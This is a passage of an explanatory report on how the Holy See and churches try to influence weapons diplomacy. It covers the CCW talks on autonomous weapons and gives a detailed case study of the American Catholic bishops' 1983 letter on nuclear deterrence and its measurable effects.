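# The Holy See and religious bodies in the diplomacy of autonomous weapons

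## The Holy See, the weapons convention and how influence can be judged

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2013 governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict such weapons, mostly in Geneva, at meetings of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, or "the Convention"). The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a full party with the same rights as the United States or Russia. Churches, bishops' conferences, interfaith groups and faith-based campaign organisations attend as lobbyists. In November 2026 the parties gave their expert group two more years to draft an international instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

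Long before autonomous weapons became an issue, religious bodies argued with governments over nuclear missiles in the 1980s and later backed bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Governments sometimes did what the churches had asked, but it is much less clear how often they did so because the churches had asked. Judging this requires knowing who takes part in which talks, under what rules, and what would count as evidence of influence.

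### Two legal persons under one pope

The Holy See is the pope together with the offices through which he governs the Church. Vatican City is a territory inside Rome, with 764 inhabitants in June 2023, according to NYU Law's *Researching the Law of the Vatican City State*. The pope heads both, so newspapers use the names interchangeably. The distinction matters in arms diplomacy because the Holy See, not Vatican City, joins the treaties and sends the ambassadors.

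The Holy See is also far older than Vatican City. Germelmann (2009), in *Heiliger Stuhl und Vatikanstaat in der internationalen Gemeinschaft*, counts it among the oldest subjects of international law (entities that can hold legal rights and duties), whereas Vatican City dates only from the Lateran Treaties, which the Holy See concluded with Italy on 11 February 1929. *On the status of the holy see in international law* argues that the Holy See's power to make treaties cannot come from the territory, because it negotiated the treaty as the supreme organ of the Church before Vatican City existed.

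Lawyers disagree about the Holy See's legal status. Ryngaert argues in *The Legal Status of the Holy See* that it is a legal person of its own kind, not a state, and owes its standing to its "spiritual sovereignty" as the centre of the Catholic Church. In *The International Legal Status of the Vatican/Holy See Complex*, Morss (2015) examined the usual grounds for treating the Vatican and the Holy See together as something like a state and found them inadequate. Other governments have mostly not raised the question. When Palestine joined the Convention in 2015, Canada and Israel each filed a statement that it was not a state and could not join. Neither has filed a comparable statement about the Holy See, according to the entries in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons*.

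### A seat without a vote and a seat with a veto

The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations in New York since 6 April 1964. The General Assembly resolution *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004) gives it ten entitlements, including the rights to speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers, circulate documents and co-sponsor drafts that mention it. It may not vote or put forward candidates. The Holy See therefore could not join the 163 countries that voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

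There is an exception that matters for treaties. In a note on how to apply the resolution, the United Nations (2004) explained that because the Holy See belongs to at least one UN specialised agency, it takes part on equal terms, with a vote, in any UN conference open to "all States". Governments often negotiate treaties at such conferences.

The Holy See needs no exception to take part in the Convention. It acceded (joined without having signed earlier) on 22 July 1997, and the treaty took effect for it on 22 January 1998. In a declaration attached to its accession, it gave an unusual reason for joining. The parties had tightened the Convention's rules on landmines the year before, but the Holy See called the changes "insufficient and inadequate" and said it was joining to support every effort towards a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. It has since carried out the routine duties of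 a party. In October 2006 its Secretariat of State filed a compliance report, *Reporting Formats for Article 13 paragraph 4 and Article 11 paragraph 2* (2006), on the same form that every other government uses.

A party to the convention can submit working papers, propose wording, attend closed meetings and object to decisions. Because the parties decide by consensus, an objection from the Holy See has the same formal force as one from China. But objecting is of little practical use to the Holy See, because an objection can only block a text, and a delegation that wants more rules gains little by blocking weak ones. The veto mainly helps governments that are satisfied with the status quo.

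### How the Convention works

Governments adopted the Convention in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. It is a framework treaty, with procedures and general principles in the main text and the restrictions in separate protocols. There are now five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Under Article 4, a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins, and the others are optional. The Holy See's acceptances include the amended mines protocol and the one on explosive remnants, according to The Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019), a country profile from a group that tracks the landmine treaties.

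A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that chose to accept it. Yet the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can prevent the others from writing it. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, describes consensus as the absence of objection. The chair proposes a text, and it stands without a vote if no delegation formally objects. A delegation that stays silent may still disagree with parts of the text, put its reservations on record, and later decline to join the resulting treaty. Governments also tend to reuse wording from consensus texts in later documents as "agreed language", without renegotiating it, so a phrase can last for decades.

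The consensus rule is firmer in practice than on paper because it rests largely on custom. Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1981), any party may propose a new protocol, and a majority of at least eighteen parties can have a conference called. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on arms negotiations, pointed out that Article 8 does not contain the word "consensus"; it provides that a conference "may agree" on protocols and adopt them in the same manner as the Convention. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer back to Article 8 on how to take decisions. Ebo and Prizeman see an advantage in the consensus rule because it has kept militarily significant states in the talks, including some that doubt the need for new rules. The United States, Russia,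 China, India and Israel are all parties. The drawback is that one objector can act as a veto, and Ebo and Prizeman note, of another UN disarmament body, that states with the same objection can then hide behind the one that voices it. That makes it hard to count opponents from the public record.

The parties, 128 of them in 2026, meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference roughly every five years. Between those meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts does the work. Despite the group's name, every party is a member and most of those who speak are diplomats. The parties first set up such a group in 2001, and since 2017 it has worked on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, the term in UN documents. In 2018 it agreed on ten guiding principles. The group's mandate, a short text, determines what it may do by setting its subject, number of meeting days and goal. Much of the diplomacy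 is about the verb in that text, because an instruction to "discuss" or "elaborate" is not an instruction to "negotiate" a treaty.

Campaigners, including religious ones, have a weaker position than the Holy See. Under the 2006 draft rules, non-governmental organisations could attend public meetings and hand out papers, but their representatives could speak only if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved. Smaller working groups normally met in private. At one annual meeting, observers had to leave while the parties discussed the expert group's next mandate, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and itself one of the observers. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so the parties met informally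 instead (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Chairs sometimes make up for these limits. In January 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, went through the latest draft with observers online (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). But observers depend on the chair to share a text, while the Holy See receives it by right.

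### The terms governments argue over

A clear example of an autonomous weapon is a drone that circles over a stretch of front until its sensors match something to a stored image of a tank, then dives on it without human approval. The soldier who launches it does not know which vehicle it will hit, or when.

An air-defence gun on a warship is harder to classify. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, aims and fires faster than any sailor could. The definition, read literally, covers it. But the crew switched it on for a particular threat, it fires only at fast objects inside a small zone, someone is watching, and the crew can turn it off. Few governments want to give such guns up, so those who draft rules must either exclude them from the definition or allow them under conditions. An old-fashioned landmine is also hard to classify, because it too kills without further human action,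 and whether a pressure plate "selects" a target depends on the definition.

Human control is the degree of human judgment and supervision over the use of force that any rules would require. Nobody has settled the wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a paper by the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and one by eleven European governments on the "human element". "Control" suggests that somebody can still intervene after launch, whereas "judgement" could mean only that a commander thought carefully before launch, and "element" commits a government to even less. Another question is when a human must be involved. Balthasar (2026), in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, a commentary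 on a Catholic website, holds that oversight must cover a weapon's entire life cycle and not only the moment of attack.

The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibited tier usually covers weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Many campaigners would also prohibit every system that targets people. Rules for the regulated tier might limit what kind of target a weapon may search for, over what area and for how long. The general idea has wide support. In 2025 the United States, Britain, Japan and eight other governments submitted draft articles whose title included the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures". The dispute is over where to draw the line between the tiers and whether the result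 should be a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that legally obliges the states that join it.

A moratorium is an agreed halt to development or use while negotiations go on. It need not sort weapons into tiers, so it looks simpler than a treaty, but states must still agree on exactly what to halt, including whether the halt covers air-defence guns.

### Just war theory and the public conscience

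Religious arguments about weapons draw heavily on just war theory, a tradition that sets moral conditions for going to war and for conduct in it. A legitimate authority must decide to go to war, for a just cause such as defence against attack, and with the intention of restoring peace. War must be the last resort, have a reasonable chance of success, and promise to do less harm than it prevents. Fighters must not aim at civilians, and any incidental harm they cause must be in proportion to the military gain. Catholics now argue over whether the theory is out of date, but its conditions on conduct have close counterparts in international humanitarian law, so papal diplomats and military lawyers share a good deal of vocabulary.

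The Convention's preamble offers religious bodies a second point of contact. In it, the parties confirm that where no treaty rule applies, people in war remain protected by principles derived from custom, from humanity and from "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers dispute how much legal force those words have, but a religious body can still cite them and present its moral teaching, and the views of its members, as evidence of the public conscience.

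### Four routes

The most direct way to influence the talks is to have a delegation in them, and the Holy See is the only religious institution that does. Its delegation submits papers, proposes wording and talks with other missions. In late October 2026, for example, the diplomats preparing the Review Conference consulted missions in Geneva on the next mandate, in closed meetings that campaigners could not attend.

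Public moral teaching has a much wider audience. Popes, synods and church leaders address believers and everyone else, hoping to persuade soldiers, engineers and ministers that some weapons are unacceptable. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) reported that, ahead of the November 2026 conference, Leo XIV urged governments to agree on stricter rules for autonomous weapons. Governments can praise this kind of teaching without changing their policies.

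Domestic pressure can hurt governments politically. A national church can lobby its own parliament, preach about a defence decision and mobilise its members to protest or vote. This should work best where ministers need those members' votes and have the power to make the decision, so it is probably far more effective in democracies than in Russia or China.

Lastly, religious organisations join campaign coalitions alongside secular groups. The main one in this field is Stop Killer Robots, which lobbies for a treaty and tracks governments' positions. A small church agency gains research, access and numbers by joining, but it can no longer easily show what it contributed to a result.

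### Four tests of influence

Any of the routes might produce a result of one of four kinds, and each kind needs its own evidence.

One sign of influence is that a phrase or demand from a religious body appears in a text that governments accept. Showing this requires a dated proposal, an earlier draft without the phrase and a later draft with it. These drafts are easier to compare for autonomous weapons because the expert group's chair has issued dated versions of the draft, which he calls the "rolling text", since November 2024. It is also necessary to check that nobody else proposed the same words first. A common phrase such as "human control" could have come from many sources, so its presence proves little. Because silence counts as consent, adopted wording also does not show that any particular government changed its mind.

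Showing that a government's declared position changed requires two official statements, one earlier and one later, that differ on a point the religious body had pressed. A change of tone is not enough, because a government that "shares the concerns" of the pope may still oppose a treaty. Linking the change to the religious body requires further evidence, such as cabinet papers, a parliamentary debate or later testimony from officials.

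A treaty signature or a vote is the easiest test to document, since registers list signatures and the UN records votes. Governments can also explain their votes, and sometimes they give the reason. It matters who signed, because a country that never had the weapon and never planned to may have given up nothing by signing.

One test of influence is whether a government cancels, delays, limits or withdraws a weapon. Budgets, procurement decisions and deployment records can show that this happened but seldom show why, because programmes also end because of cost, technical failure or a change in the military threat. Only records from inside the government can separate these causes with any confidence. A government may also drop a weapon without changing its stated policy, or change its policy and keep the weapon, so this test and the test of declared positions can give opposite answers for the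 same country.

Agreement between a government and a church does not by itself show that the church influenced the government. The two may have reached the same view separately, after listening to the same military lawyers or Red Cross delegates. The church may have taken up a demand that diplomats had already made popular. Lobbyists also tend to visit ministers who are likely to say yes, and a minister may quote the pope to support a decision made for other reasons.

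November 2026 shows why religious influence is hard to judge. Leo XIV asked for stricter rules, but so did the UN Secretary-General, and the Red Cross wanted binding ones. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but that figure alone cannot show whether the pope persuaded any of them. Better evidence would be a government that changed position soon after a religious intervention and gave it as a reason, while similar governments that had no such intervention did not change. Judging influence by whether a treaty results could also understate it, because under consensus a religious body might persuade dozens of governments and a single objector could still block the treaty.

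## Nuclear deterrence and the American bishops' letter, 1963 to 1983

The letter on nuclear war that the American Catholic bishops adopted in May 1983 is the best-documented case of a church pressing a government about its weapons. The bishops circulated their drafts, officials answered in writing, the Reagan Library has since opened some of the files, and a national survey asked Americans about military spending in both 1983 and 1984. All four tests of influence can therefore be used on the letter. In it, the bishops applied teaching that popes and a Church council had developed over the previous twenty years.

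### Papal teaching, 1963 to 1982

In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter). He asked governments to stop the arms race, cut their stockpiles equally and at the same time, ban nuclear weapons and agree on a method of control. He argued that lasting peace depended on mutual trust, not on equality of arms.

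In December 1965 the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities as "a crime against God and man himself". It did not judge whether threatening such an attack was also wrong. On deterrence, which means preventing attack by threatening retaliation, the council observed only that many people thought it the most effective way available to keep "peace of a sort". Catholics could therefore still disagree about whether a government may threaten such an attack to avoid ever having to carry it out.

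In 1976 the American bishops taught that it was wrong to attack civilian populations and also wrong to threaten to attack them as part of a strategy of deterrence. Three years later Cardinal John Krol testified on their behalf for the SALT II treaty, a Soviet-American agreement to cap long-range missiles and bombers. He said the Church could tolerate nuclear weapons only if negotiations brought real reductions and eventually phased out deterrence altogether.

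Pope John Paul II took a similar position in June 1982. In *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (1982), a text for a UN special session on disarmament, he wrote that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" in the conditions of the time, provided that it rested on a balance of forces and was a step towards progressive disarmament, not an end in itself. He called it a "minimum" with which nobody should be satisfied, because it always carried a real danger of explosion. Nebel and Giudetti, in *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church*, regard this address as the high point of the Church's conditional approval of deterrence.

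Few people noticed the sentence at the time. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press and Nuclear Deterrence*, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, read the message out in French on 11 June to an almost empty press gallery. But the sentence mattered a great deal to the American bishops, who were drafting their letter. Because the pope had accepted deterrence with conditions, they could hardly condemn it outright, and they would need to ask whether American policy met those conditions before endorsing it.

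### How the bishops wrote the letter

After their general meeting in November 1980, the month Americans elected Ronald Reagan, the bishops set up a committee to write a pastoral letter, a teaching document for their Church. The publication note in the finished letter, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), dates the first draft to June 1982 and the second to November 1982. Archbishop Joseph Bernardin of Cincinnati, later a cardinal in Chicago, chaired the five-man committee, which deliberately included members who disagreed. Bishop Thomas Gumbleton of Detroit had co-founded the American branch of the peace movement Pax Christi (Pattison, 2022, *Bishops wrestled with possibility of nuclear annihilation in pastoral letter*), while Bishop John O'Connor came from the Military Vicariate, which serves Catholics in the armed forces.

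The committee questioned theologians, arms control specialists, former defence secretaries and serving officials. The Reagan Library's *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983 (3)* (2021) contains a government record of one session, held on 13 May 1982. Eugene Rostow, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the committee that American nuclear weapons had kept the peace since 1945 and that the Soviet Union was now ahead in some areas. He thought Soviet leaders would give up their advantage only if they expected something worse otherwise. Bernardin asked why the administration still opposed SALT II, and Rostow answered that the treaty would leave American land-based missiles vulnerable. Bishop George Fulcher of Columbus asked why the Soviets should be serious in the meantime if serious negotiations had to wait for parity, which would take years. Rostow replied that the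 United States wanted equality in deterrent power and was therefore justified in asking the Soviets to give up more.

Officials also watched individual bishops, including James Hickey, the archbishop of Washington, who had many policymakers in his diocese. In March 1982 he backed a resolution by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield for a "mutual and verifiable freeze" on the testing, production and further deployment of nuclear weapons, to be followed by reductions. In June he sent his parishes a letter on the subject. An official at the arms control agency reviewed it almost line by line and complained that Hickey wished for an end to the arms race without proposing any alternative to deterrence, and that his reading list included no government publication. The official also saw a chance to argue that bishops who disliked the threat of mutual destruction ought to prefer Reagan's proposed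 cuts to a freeze that would preserve it.

The White House took up the first draft of the joint letter in July 1982. Clare Boothe Luce, a Catholic writer and former ambassador, had asked the national security adviser, William Clark, for his views. His staff drafted a reply, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (2019), complaining that the bishops had ignored American proposals for arms reductions, misunderstood American targeting policy, and wrongly asked the United States to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons.

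The second draft came out just before the November 1982 elections and called for a "halt" to the testing, production and deployment of new strategic weapons. By then the letter was front-page news, and bishops outside the United States were uneasy. The Vatican arranged a meeting in Rome on 18 and 19 January 1983. The Europeans were expected to urge moderation there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US bishops doing A-paper hear Europeans' views*, but The Press' *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983) placed the English and Scottish bishops closer to the Americans. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter* reported that Bernardin said afterwards that everyone agreed on the principles and that any differences were over how to apply them to "concrete reality".

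The third draft, released in early April, was softer in places. It gave more credit to American disarmament efforts and was more critical of the Soviet Union. It also dropped an argument that deterrence was a "sinful situation" to be tolerated because unilateral disarmament would be more dangerous. The committee had decided that this meant choosing the lesser of two evils, which Catholic teaching rejects on matters such as abortion, according to Time's *The Bishops Stand Firm*. Most visibly, the bishops now wanted to "curb" new weapons rather than "halt" them. Heard (1983), in *Catholic Teachers Urged To Address Nuclear-War Issues*, reported Bernardin's explanation that the committee had made the text more "flexible" to suit some conservative clergy and the Reagan administration.

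The full conference reversed that change, although the bishops knew the administration preferred the new wording. When they met in Chicago on 2 and 3 May 1983, they restored "halt" and then adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9, according to the official summary by the United States Catholic Conference (1983).

### The argument, step by step

The bishops claimed more authority for some statements in the letter than for others. Some, such as the rule against killing civilians on purpose, are principles they considered binding on everyone. Others apply those principles to facts that informed people may read differently, and Catholics had to take these seriously but could reject them in good conscience. The bishops gave their view on the first use of nuclear weapons as an example of the second kind.

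The bishops first considered attacks on populations. Just war theory's two rules on conduct are discrimination, which requires sparing civilians, and proportionality, which requires keeping harm in proportion. A nuclear strike meant to destroy a city violates the rule of discrimination whatever the provocation. The bishops applied this even to retaliation after an enemy had destroyed American cities, and added that no Christian could rightly carry out an order to deliberately kill civilians.

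The bishops could not see any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale". This directly challenged NATO, which planned to use battlefield nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, where it expected to face superior numbers of Soviet tanks. Former officials and other expert witnesses had told the bishops that commanders under attack, with poor information and little time, would probably lose control, and that the targets and the numbers of weapons would both grow. Since nobody could be confident of stopping this escalation, the bishops judged the moral risk of starting a nuclear war too great. They accepted that NATO could not change at once, but urged it to move quickly to a "no first use" policy while building up a conventional defence to replace the nuclear one.

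The bishops questioned, but did not ban, a limited reply to an enemy's nuclear attack on, say, an airfield far from any town. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening in such an exchange, whether commanders could keep choosing their targets carefully, whether computers might fail, and whether millions would still die. Until they had satisfactory answers, they would remain "highly skeptical" that a nuclear war could be limited, and they placed the burden of proof on those who thought it could.

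The bishops turned to deterrence only then. They started from the principle that a government may not intend to kill the innocent, even as part of a strategy to prevent war, so it mattered what American forces planned to hit. Officials had assured the committee that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. The bishops accepted that this answered the objection about discrimination, at least in principle, but it did not answer the one about proportionality. They had been told that the American war plan listed 60 "military" targets in Moscow and 40,000 across the Soviet Union. Administration officials also agreed, in consultations with the committee, that once a nuclear exchange became substantial, deaths from attacks on military targets would be almost indistinguishable from deaths from deliberate attacks on cities.

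The bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", with three conditions. Nuclear weapons could exist only to prevent others from using theirs, which ruled out plans for fighting and "prevailing" in a long nuclear war. The United States could seek enough weapons to deter, but not superiority. And the government had to judge each new weapon or doctrine by whether it made disarmament more likely.

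These conditions led the bishops to oppose missiles that were easy to destroy but could quickly destroy protected targets such as enemy missile silos, since such missiles are most useful to whoever fires first. The bishops added in a note that several strategic experts put the MX, a large new land-based American missile, in this category, along with the Pershing II, a medium-range American missile intended for Europe. They also asked for a halt to new systems on both sides, deep cuts, a complete ban on nuclear tests and the removal of short-range nuclear weapons.

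### Objections and replies

Officials objected most strongly to the bishops' position on the first use of nuclear weapons. Clark's draft reply accepted that escalation was a serious danger but argued that it begins whenever major powers start fighting, with or without nuclear weapons. It added that a promise not to use nuclear weapons first could not be verified and might make war and escalation more likely by persuading Moscow that it could invade Western Europe with bearable losses. Some West Germans were blunter. Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops* described renouncing first use as a "time-worn Soviet demand", which the Warsaw Pact had repeated in January 1983, and noted that the East German party newspaper had printed passages from the second draft of the bishops' letter.

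In reply, the bishops conceded in the final text that deterring nuclear attack in Europe might need nuclear weapons "for a time", and they tied the pledge to stronger conventional forces, but they did not give up the principle. The two sides were closer on the facts than their tone suggests. Clark's draft quoted Alexander Haig, the former secretary of state, as saying that American governments had always believed a nuclear war could escape control. The administration thought this danger kept the Soviets from attacking, whereas the bishops thought it made the threat immoral to carry out. Which view is right depends on how much more likely a conventional war would become without the nuclear threat, which neither side could measure.

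Edward Rowny, the chief American negotiator on strategic weapons and a Catholic, raised a different objection in material that Hickey's diocese circulated. If the United States cut its forces to a minimum, he argued, the few missiles left after a Soviet first strike could usefully be aimed only at cities, so the president would have to choose between surrender and mass murder. On this view, larger and more accurate forces are more moral because they give a president targets other than cities. The bishops agreed that aiming at military forces was better for civilians. But they replied that weapons accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles also frighten the other side into firing early, and that many "discriminating" strikes would together still kill enormous numbers of people. This is a strong argument against the forces Rowny preferred, but a weaker defence of the bishops' own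 position, because they had forbidden strikes on cities, distrusted strikes on missiles, and gave no example of a retaliatory strike they would approve.

Lay Catholic conservatives questioned whether bishops should be settling such matters. Michael Novak, a Catholic philosopher, was the main author of a rival letter, "Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age", which more than 200 people reviewed in draft. Copies went to Bernardin's committee and to the Vatican before the vote, according to Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*. The letter's central point, in Crisis Magazine's *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age Part II*, was that everyone must try to prevent nuclear war, but that choosing the strategy most likely to prevent it is a prudential judgement, meaning a practical one about particular circumstances. The bishops had largely conceded this by saying that their specific judgements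 did not bind consciences. The two sides still disagreed about whether bishops should publish such judgements, given that newspapers and voters would not read the qualifications.

The complaint continued after the vote. In 1986 Crisis Magazine's *Bishops in the Dark* accused the bishops of wanting to give up deterrence for disarmament and "mutual trust" with the Soviet Union. The bishops had quoted "mutual trust" from John XXIII as a distant aim, while accepting deterrence for the present.

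Other Catholics, including some bishops, thought that the letter conceded too much. They pointed out that deterrence had not led to disarmament, and feared that the government would quote the letter's acceptance of deterrence without its conditions. The bishops printed these criticisms in the letter and called them well grounded, but declined to condemn deterrence because doing so would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". Later critics could check policy against the conditions. Fifteen years later, *75 U.S. Catholic Bishops* restated them and noted that deterrence had been acceptable only as an interim measure combined with clear steps towards disarmament. Pope Francis later condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use.

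### What the administration and the bishops took from each other

On 15 January 1983, three days before the Rome meeting, Clark replied for the administration, writing to Bernardin that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such". He said its targets were Soviet armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war. He would not promise to spare everything inside a city, because the Soviets might then move their forces there for protection. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, gave a similar assurance in his annual report to Congress on 1 February and in a letter to O'Connor on 9 February.

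This was mostly an explanation of existing declared policy, though it looks like a change. Clark's staff had written in July 1982 that targeting Soviet civilians as such was not American policy, and had presented this as the outcome of a longer development in strategy. The bishops themselves noted that the actual war plans had changed little over the years, while public descriptions of them had changed a good deal. The bishops obtained a clear statement, signed by senior officials, that anybody could later quote.

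Weinberger told Congress that "under no circumstances" might nuclear weapons be used deliberately "for the purpose of destroying populations". The bishops' final text uses the phrases "under no circumstances" and "for the purpose of destroying" to rule out the use of nuclear weapons against population centres. The match is too close to be a coincidence, and since two drafts of the letter were already public, the Pentagon may well have borrowed the bishops' language. Even if it did, the words suited the policy it already had.

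The administration's influence on the bishops is easier to show than the reverse. The bishops addressed two of the three complaints in Clark's July draft. Their first draft had left out American arms proposals, and the final letter mentions Reagan's, though it says only that they "are said to be" designed to achieve deep cuts. The letter also quotes Clark's assurance on targeting at length and relies on it in judging deterrence. On first use, the bishops softened the timetable but still called for a no-first-use pledge, which NATO did not adopt.

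The White House also looked for other religious allies. In December 1982 the National Association of Evangelicals invited Reagan to address its convention in Orlando the following March. In a letter now in the Reagan Library, its Washington office told a presidential aide that a speech on national defence could be "strategic politically", and mentioned that the Catholic bishops were "drifting". Reagan used the speech to call the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and to argue against a nuclear freeze. In April he spoke at a convention of Catholic educators that Bernardin also addressed, but discussed tax credits for school fees, not nuclear weapons. He evidently wanted to court Catholic voters on a subject where he and the bishops agreed.

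### The freeze vote, the MX and the budget

On 4 May 1983, a day after the bishops' vote, the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a Soviet-American nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's report at the time, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, described the resolution as a response to the mass movement for a freeze that had emerged early in 1982, and noted that opponents had been holding off certain passage for nearly two months. The majority therefore existed before the bishops met in Chicago, which is a reason not to credit them with the result. The resolution was also weak, since it was non-binding, the Senate was unlikely to pass it, and Reagan's supporters had won an amendment, by 221 to 203, under which the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time.

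The freeze movement was ahead of the bishops at every stage. Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution in March 1982, three months before the first draft of the letter. It sought to stop "testing, production and further deployment", nearly the same list as in the bishops' call for a halt. The bishops explained in a note that they had chosen their own language because they did not want to endorse one political initiative or have others use their words against it. In November 1982 nine states held votes on a freeze and eight approved it. Organisers had put the question on the ballot well before the bishops' second draft appeared. Because that draft came out just before the election, Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* joked that the voters had "followed their advice". New Jersey's version, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, also proposed spending the savings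 on "human needs and tax reduction", which would have attracted voters with no interest in Catholic teaching.

The bishops wrote that people now understood the danger of nuclear war largely because scientists and physicians had described what it would do to them. The letter may still have helped the freeze movement by making it respectable. A call for a halt from 238 bishops, many of them from conservative dioceses, was harder to dismiss as naive or pro-Soviet than one from a peace group. That could have swayed an undecided congressman, but showing it would require testimony from one, and the freeze offers little evidence of a change in policy because it never became law.

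The letter had no clear success in changing weapons policy. Reagan wanted to put 100 MX missiles in existing silos, the combination of a vulnerable launcher and a silo-destroying warhead that the bishops opposed. Later in May 1983 both houses of Congress released money for test flights. In 1985 Congress limited the missiles in silos to 50, and the first became operational the next year. The limit addressed the bishops' complaint about vulnerability, but strategists and members of Congress had argued for years about how to protect the missile, and the bishops had taken the point from experts. The military budget kept growing in real terms until the 1985 fiscal year. It then fell slowly under pressure from large federal deficits, so the church could not claim credit for the lower spending it had wanted.

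### Did the letter change Catholic opinion?

The best evidence that the bishops changed anything concerns ordinary Catholics. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, argued in 1985 that the letter had turned them sharply against arms spending. He used the General Social Survey, which in those years asked a new national sample of Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". He found that opposition to such spending was 20% higher among Catholics in the 1984 sample than among those in the 1983 sample.

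The comparison has problems, several of which Wald (1992) set out in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* when he retested it. The survey draws a new sample each year, so it cannot track changes in any individual's opinion. Its question is about military spending in general, but the letter was mainly about nuclear weapons. In 1984 the survey organisation also split its sample to test new wordings. About a third of respondents heard the old question, a third heard "national defense" and the rest heard "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only those who heard the old question. The full sample was about 1,500 people, roughly a quarter of them Catholic, so his "after" group had little more than a hundred Catholics. A 20-point jump is still larger than chance would usually produce in a group that small, but the estimate is rough. Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found that Catholics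 and Protestants differed only on the old wording, and concluded that they did not really differ.

Wald disagreed with them because he considered the old wording more precise. He pooled the answers to the first two versions, which had the same pattern of responses, and dropped the third. He found that the letter set off a "sharp but short-lived" reaction against military spending among American Catholics, which supports Greeley for a short period. Two other findings make it more plausible that the letter was the cause. Catholic opinion on other kinds of public spending stayed about the same, so Catholics were not simply becoming more liberal. The shift was also greatest among those most attached to the Church, who in earlier decades had tended to be more nationalistic than other Catholics. A general fear of nuclear war would not obviously have moved the most devout furthest.

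Comparing Catholics with Protestants helps separate the letter's effect on opinion from that of the freeze movement. Both groups had lived through the freeze campaign, the quarrel over missiles and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas shown in November 1983, so any change they shared cannot be credited to the bishops. The letter's effect should therefore appear as a wider gap between the two groups, but by 1985 there was little sign of one. In a Gallup poll that year, Catholics were 5% more inclined than Protestants to think that the United States spent too much on defence, about the same difference as before the letter. However, the earlier figures may already include some of the letter's effect, because by early 1983 two drafts had been in the news for months.

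It is also uncertain how many Catholics knew about the letter. Fewer than a third recognised it four years later. Jim Castelli, who wrote a book on how the bishops produced it, told U.S. Catholic that this figure is misleading on its own because publicity had peaked in 1983. He thought the letter won acceptance because it matched what American Catholics already believed. Wald raised the possibility that Catholics had instead absorbed the bishops' ideas without knowing where they came from. The existing surveys cannot rule out either explanation. Two studies Wald cites found that telling people the message came from the bishops did not change how likely they were to agree with it.

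Parish priests did little to spread the letter. A survey in the diocese of Richmond found that only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In 1989 just 28% of Catholics said they had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, almost the same share as among Protestants, while more than 70% had received guidance from the clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops' conference had sent out information about the letter but gave parishes no programme for discussing it.

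## Churches and the missile dispute in Europe, 1977 to 1987

The American bishops adopted their letter on nuclear war in 1983, after their government had decided which missiles it wanted. Dutch churches could make their case while the decision was still open. From December 1979 to November 1985, four Dutch governments in a row put off deciding whether to take American missiles. The Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA), which led all four, relied heavily on churchgoing voters.

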